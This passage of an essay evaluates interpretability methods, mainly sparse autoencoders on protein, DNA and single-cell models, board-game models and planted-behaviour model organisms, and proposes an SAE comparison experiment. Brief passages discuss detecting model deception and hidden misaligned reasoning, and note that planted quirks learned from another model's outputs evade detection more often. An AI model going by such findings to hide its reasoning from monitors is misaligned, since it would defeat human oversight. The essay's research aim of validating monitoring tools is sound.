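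Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. "Major" seems premature for a result based on 25 test subjects. Cancer researchers were already using fragment lengths, so someone could also have tried them for Alzheimer's without an SAE. The SAE raised the priority of testing a known type of measurement, which is useful when there are many candidates to test.

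### The model, the dictionary and the world

Even if larger studies confirm the biomarker, they won't show that the nine features are the units Pleiades uses. Another SAE might divide fragment length among five features or twenty and lead researchers to the same hypothesis. Goodfire's supervised probes also recovered length from the same layer, so the information was available without an SAE. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. A poor decomposition can still lead to a good hypothesis, as long as it groups the relevant information well enough for someone to notice it.

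*From Observation to Insight* raises the more fundamental objection that interpretability explains the model and not the world. The paper supports this with an experiment on models trained to predict planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately without having learned Newton's laws, so interpreting them more carefully could not have recovered the laws. The paper concludes that a model has to learn explanatory mechanisms during training, because researchers can't later extract mechanisms that the model never learned.

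The objection matters most for claims about mechanisms, such as how a protein folds. It matters less for a biomarker, which only has to stay correlated with the disease in new patients. Similarly, a model can correctly fill in a missing annotation even if it does so by comparing sequences.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues accept the gap and treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must test with evidence from outside the model. For the Alzheimer's biomarker, that evidence would be fragment lengths from many more patients and an experiment on why the lengths change, neither of which requires Pleiades or its SAE.

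## Whether biological models can validate interpretability methods

Some researchers want to use biological evidence to test interpretability methods. If SAEs reliably find zinc fingers and exons, which databases can confirm, perhaps researchers can also trust SAEs on language models, where there is little to check the results against.

Kendiukhov makes this case most directly, calling biological models arguably the best real testbed for interpretability methods. A researcher who finds a circuit in a language model usually has no outside reality to compare it with. For a single-cell model, there are pathway databases, perturbation screens and well-studied regulatory networks. The full argument needs five premises:

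1. Language models lack independent labels for their features.
2. Biology has such labels.
3. A biological model that predicts well represents the labelled concepts.
4. A method that recovers those concepts is therefore reading the model correctly.
5. A method that works on biological models will also work on language models.

### What the labels describe

Language does have some labels. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained many probes to find syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in a model's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags on forum posts. But people assign these labels by reading the same text as the model, so the labels cover only what a reader would notice. Some biological labels come from experiments on molecules, which makes them more independent of the model's input, although the databases have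 large gaps.

The bigger difficulty is that biological labels describe organisms, while an interpretability method is supposed to describe a model. Swiss-Prot records where a protein binds zinc, but not whether ESM-2 uses that site to make its predictions. The table below shows how a score based on Swiss-Prot would treat an interpretability claim that ESM-2 uses a real zinc-binding site.

| | ESM-2 uses the site | ESM-2 does not use the site |
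|---|---|---|
| The method reports it | Right about the model, counted as a success | Wrong about the model, counted as a success |
| The method misses it | Wrong about the model, counted as a failure | Right about the model, counted as a failure |

The score is correct only when ESM-2 uses the site. The testbed argument therefore depends on models using most of the concepts biologists have labelled.

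Kendiukhov's study of attention shows how easily claims about cells can be confused with claims about the model. Attention did not help predict the effects of suppressing a gene, which is a good reason to stop using it as a map of gene regulation. But attention could still accurately reflect how Geneformer moves information between genes, because the experiment tested only a claim about cells.

### When a model predicts well without the concept

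A model can make good predictions without representing the concept that a biologist would use. For example, models of planetary orbits predicted paths accurately without having learned Newton's laws. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) uses this example to warn against treating accurate models of the brain and behaviour as explanations of them. In genomics, Zhou and colleagues point out that GC content or the frequencies of nucleotide pairs can predict regulatory activity well, so a model may not need to represent binding sites.

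When only three of 48 transcription factors passed the CRISPRi test, the fault could have been in Geneformer, the SAE or the screen, so a result like this can't be used to evaluate SAEs.

The best reply is to check first that the information is there. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, did this with two small transformers that predict moves in chess and Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, but the chess model's next move is legal 99.8% of the time, so it must keep track of the board in some form. The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways:

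- Coverage takes each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, finds the feature that detects it best, and averages these best F1 scores over all properties. There are 768 properties in chess (64 squares and 12 kinds of piece) and 128 in Othello.
- Reconstruction uses only features that detect some property with a precision of at least 0.95 in 1,000 games. It then measures how well those features together recover the whole board in 1,000 other games.

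| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a randomised model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes recovered the board almost perfectly, so the low coverage must be due to the SAEs, not missing information. The SAEs' board reconstruction is much closer to the probes' level. Many features may therefore respond to combinations of pieces and together contain most of the board, even though few match a single square.

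Researchers could do the same for proteins by training a probe for every Swiss-Prot concept and scoring SAEs only on the concepts the probes can find. They would need to train probes on a randomised model too, because a probe can also find concepts that are obvious from the input.

### When the concept is there but unused

A probe and an SAE can both recover information that the model never uses. Hu and colleagues give the example of the human visual system, where researchers can use signals from many areas to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Language models similarly encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

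Interventions can test whether a model uses a feature. Removing certain motif and domain features from ESM-2 made it worse at predicting contacts, so the model uses at least some of the concepts that biologists have labelled. But an intervention can show that something matters without showing what it does. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song immediately because the sudden change disturbs other circuits, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem in language models, where later parts of the network can partly compensate for an ablated attention head.

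This is a serious obstacle to explaining a model, but a smaller one to using it as a testbed. To compare two SAEs fairly, researchers need to know that a concept affects the model's predictions, but not exactly how.

Comparisons between interpretability methods need to measure the same outcome for both. Kendiukhov reports that ablating whole attention heads and MLP layers had no effect on the behaviour of single-cell models, while ablating SAE features revealed many connections between features, and concludes that features are the natural units of computation in these models. However, the first experiment measured the models' behaviour and the second measured changes in other SAE features. A small change could easily affect thousands of features without changing the behaviour, so the results don't show that either kind of unit is more natural.

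### Whether success would carry over to language models

Even a method that reads biological models correctly could fail on language models, because the two differ in several ways that might affect it.

| | ESM-2 | Evo 2 | Geneformer | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible tokens | 20 amino acids | 4 nucleotides | 20,271 genes | Usually tens of thousands or more |
| Training task | Fill in blanks | Predict the next token | Fill in blanks | Predict the next token, then learn to follow instructions |
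| Parameters | Up to 15 billion | Up to 40 billion | 316 million | Up to trillions |
| Output | Amino-acid probabilities | DNA | Gene probabilities | Dialogue, reasoning and actions |

Vocabulary size matters because SAEs on language models learn many features that respond to a single token. Heap and colleagues found that such features get high scores even in randomised networks. A protein model with a vocabulary of 20 amino acids has very few single-token features, so testing SAEs on it could miss this weakness.

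Biological models are trained on different tasks from each other and from language models. Evo 2 is the closest match to language models, since it also predicts the next token. But almost no biological testbed includes anything like the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Researchers have already trained SAEs on biological models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, so size is less of a problem than it first appears. Control experiments lag behind in scale, and the clearest evidence that a randomised protein model lacks biological features comes from an ESM-2 model with only 8 million parameters.

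The most important difference from language models is that biological models such as ESM-2 have no goals, take part in no dialogue and do not deceive. Every label in Swiss-Prot describes the input, whereas deception depends on a mismatch between what a model represents and what it tells someone. An SAE that finds every zinc finger can detect properties of a sequence, but this is very weak evidence that it would detect an intention to deceive.

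Biological models provide stronger evidence of a method's faults than of its successes. An L1 penalty shrinks feature values whatever the activations represent, and a TopK SAE can drop a feature that falls just below the cutoff in any kind of model. Biological models are useful for measuring such faults because researchers can see which concept the SAE has missed or split. If a new SAE still splits the kinase domain into 18 features, its designers should have to explain why it would do better on an abstract concept in text.

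Relying on one model is also risky, as the history of interpretability suggests. Early researchers studied InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer seemed full of neurons that responded to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this helped persuade the field that the superposition hypothesis was true and that SAEs were therefore needed. Cammarata instead attributes this apparent mixing to flaws in InceptionV1's architecture and to weak tools. In networks with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this explanation a working hypothesis, and "easy to interpret" is a subjective standard. If it is right, the quirks of one network influenced researchers' choice of methods for years.

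### An audit of methods on DNA

Zhou and colleagues' audit is a good example of a biological testbed in use. It tested attribution methods, which give each position in the input a score for its importance to a prediction. The five methods work quite differently:

- In silico mutagenesis changes each nucleotide and records how the prediction changes.
- Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.
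- DeepLIFT compares the activity of each neuron with its activity on a reference input.
- LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered versions of the sequence.
- The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position alters the model's predictions at all the others.

Zhou and colleagues applied them to three genomic models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, after training each to predict where five transcription factors bind. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases, SP1 and TBP to test for confusion with base composition, and GATA1 because its motif is short. More than 88,000 sequences had experimentally supported binding sites that they could compare with the scores.

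The methods often disagreed. The average rank correlation between two methods' scores ranged from −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME.

These correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement, because they cover every position in the sequence and most positions are unimportant. Two methods could agree completely on the motif and still rank the rest of the sequence differently. Zhou and colleagues also compared each method's top 20 positions. For the most similar pair, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the shared positions made up 49.4% of all the positions that either method chose. They describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the important positions, but if s is the number of shared positions, then

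s / (40 − s) = 0.494, so s ≈ 13

and the two methods agreed on about 13 of their top 20.

On Nucleotide Transformer v3, the methods matched binding sites reasonably well for CTCF but failed almost completely for SP1 and TBP. Most methods had a median overlap between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX and GATA1. The poor result for MAX is surprising because Zhou and colleagues had chosen it as a case where any valid method must succeed. However, the core of its motif, CACGTG, is only six letters long, which may have made it a harder case than they assumed.

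The methods may have failed on SP1 and TBP because there was no small set of important positions to find. The audit also masked each sequence's positions one by one, starting with those each method ranked most important. If a method has found what the model relies on, the predicted probability of binding should fall quickly. For SP1 and TBP, it hardly fell for any method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably found what drives the predictions. But a model that relies on overall GC content uses evidence from the whole sequence, so masking 20 or 50 positions leaves most of that evidence in place.

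If the model predicts binding without using the SP1 motif, a method that ignores the motif would be right about the model and still score zero. Researchers could check by scrambling the motif's letters, which keeps the composition the same. If the model still predicted binding, it wasn't using the motif. A sharp drop in the prediction would mean that the model was using the motif and the attribution methods had missed it.

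The disagreement between methods is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Two methods meant to measure the same thing can't both be right if they give different answers, so it is worrying that 86% of the genomics papers in Zhou and colleagues' survey used only one interpretability method. The audit did not test SAEs, so we can't infer from it whether SAE features would do better on SP1 and TBP.

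### Chess, artificial data and planted behaviour

Board games have better labels than biology because the state of the board is known completely and exactly. A model also needs most of that state to predict legal moves. Karvonen and colleagues could therefore detect differences that the usual measures did not show. For example, SAEs with 8,192 features looked no better than SAEs with 4,096 on sparsity or on how much of the model's performance they preserved, but they were better at capturing the state of the board.

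Board games may be a poor substitute for language, where most concepts are rare. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the number of active features approached 128 in some layers of an Othello model with 128 dimensions, while comparable work on a language model typically found 10 to 20 for 512 dimensions. SAEs are built on the assumption that few features are active at once, so a method could do badly on Othello simply because that assumption is wrong there. Biological models might be closer to language, since most protein domains are rare, but a TopK SAE can't show whether they are, because the researcher chooses the number of active features.

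Artificial activations are the only testbed where researchers know for certain every direction the SAE should find. But the results depend on how researchers generate the data. TopK, for example, ranked very differently in Korznikov and colleagues' simulation than in Schuster's.

Another approach is to train a particular behaviour into a language model and test whether interpretability methods can discover it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes 61 such models built from two small language models. The researchers trained in three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted nearly all the models so that those with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

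The quirks were much easier to find in some models than in others. One method tested, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in new models that had learned the quirk only from another model's outputs. No training method consistently produced the hardest models to interpret, and the ranking often changed with the quirk or the base model. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they found little valid signal.

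This is strong evidence against assuming that a method that works on one model will work on another. If rankings change between two language models of about a billion parameters, they could easily change between a protein model and a language model. But the same evidence also shows an advantage of biology, because nobody planted the concept of zinc fingers in ESM-2, so a researcher's way of inserting it can't have made it unusually easy to find.

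| Testbed | What researchers know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | Every true direction | No trained network, and results depend on the simulation |
| Chess and Othello | The whole board at every move | Many features are active at once, unlike in language |
| Planted behaviour | How the model has learned to behave | Results depend on how researchers planted it |
| Biological models | Some properties of the molecule or cell | Labels are incomplete, and the model may not use them |

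The weaknesses differ enough that an SAE that does well on all four would deserve much more trust than one that does well only on proteins.

### Which methods most need validation

Leading laboratories are moving away from the kind of interpretability that biological models are best suited to test. As Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, built by breaking the network into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals.

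Validation is more urgent when interpretability methods are used to monitor models in use. A wrong label on a published SAE feature results in a misleading paper, but a monitor's mistake might lead a developer to overlook dangerous behaviour.

Some of the newer methods are also harder to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and checked the findings with independent methods.

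Biological models can't test this method directly, because both of its parts start as copies of the model under study, and a copy of ESM-2 can't write English. Researchers could instead train an ordinary language model to describe ESM-2's activations and check its descriptions against Swiss-Prot. That would be a useful test of whether such descriptions tend to be true, but nobody uses this version of the method for safety. For now, biological models are best suited to comparing SAEs, transcoders and probes.

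### A design for comparing two sparse autoencoders

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Matryoshka SAE is better than a TopK SAE. The two designs lead to different predictions. Nesting should keep general features whole, so the Matryoshka SAE should do better on broad concepts such as the kinase domain. The TopK SAE doesn't have to reserve features for general properties, so it might do better on short ones such as zinc-binding sites. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 would be a good model for the test:

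1. Train a linear probe for each Swiss-Prot concept on one layer of ESM-2 and another on a copy with shuffled weights. Keep a concept only if the first probe finds it in unfamiliar protein families and the second doesn't.
2. Check that ESM-2 uses each remaining concept. Mask one amino acid in or beside the labelled site, remove the probe's direction from the activations at the other positions, and measure how far the probability of the correct amino acid falls. Drop the concept if random changes of the same size do as much damage.
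3. Suppose 160 concepts remain. Use 40 to choose the settings of both SAEs, and hold back 60 broad and 60 short ones for the final scores. Keep related concepts, and related proteins, on the same side of each split.
4. Train both SAEs with the same data, dictionary size and average number of active features, using five seeds for each. For each design, also train a version with a frozen random encoder.
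5. Choose the best feature for each held-back concept on one set of proteins, and calculate its F1 score on another. Measure recall per amino acid, which is stricter than recall per domain.
6. Ablate each chosen feature and repeat the measurement from step 2.

The probes select the concepts before any SAE is trained, so the selection favours neither design. But probes tend to select concepts that lie along a single direction, so the results would apply only to those concepts.

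The researcher should publish the criteria for failure before running the experiment. Zhou and colleagues recommend the same for laboratory tests of model explanations, so that nobody can choose the targets after seeing the results. The criteria might be:

| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval for the Matryoshka SAE's advantage on broad concepts lies entirely below 0.1 | The claim that nesting keeps general features whole |
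| The 95% interval for the TopK SAE's advantage on short concepts lies entirely below 0.1 | The claim that TopK captures more detail |
| An SAE's average F1 score is less than 0.1 above that of its frozen version | The value of that SAE's learned features |
| For more than half of the concepts, ablating an SAE's feature does no more damage than 95% of random changes of the same size | The claim that its features are the ones ESM-2 uses |

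The sample is large enough for these thresholds. If the difference between the two SAEs' F1 scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across concepts, the standard error for 60 concepts is

0.2 / √60 ≈ 0.026

and the 95% interval extends about 0.05 on either side. If the two SAEs were really equal, the interval would usually lie well below 0.1, so both claims could fail. With only 15 concepts of each kind, the interval would be twice as wide and the result would often be unclear.

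The researcher should then repeat the comparison on Evo 2 and the Othello model, using the same criteria. If the Matryoshka SAE did best on broad concepts in all three models, that would be a good reason to try it first on a language model. If the best SAE varied between models, the ESM-2 result would not help in choosing one for a language model.
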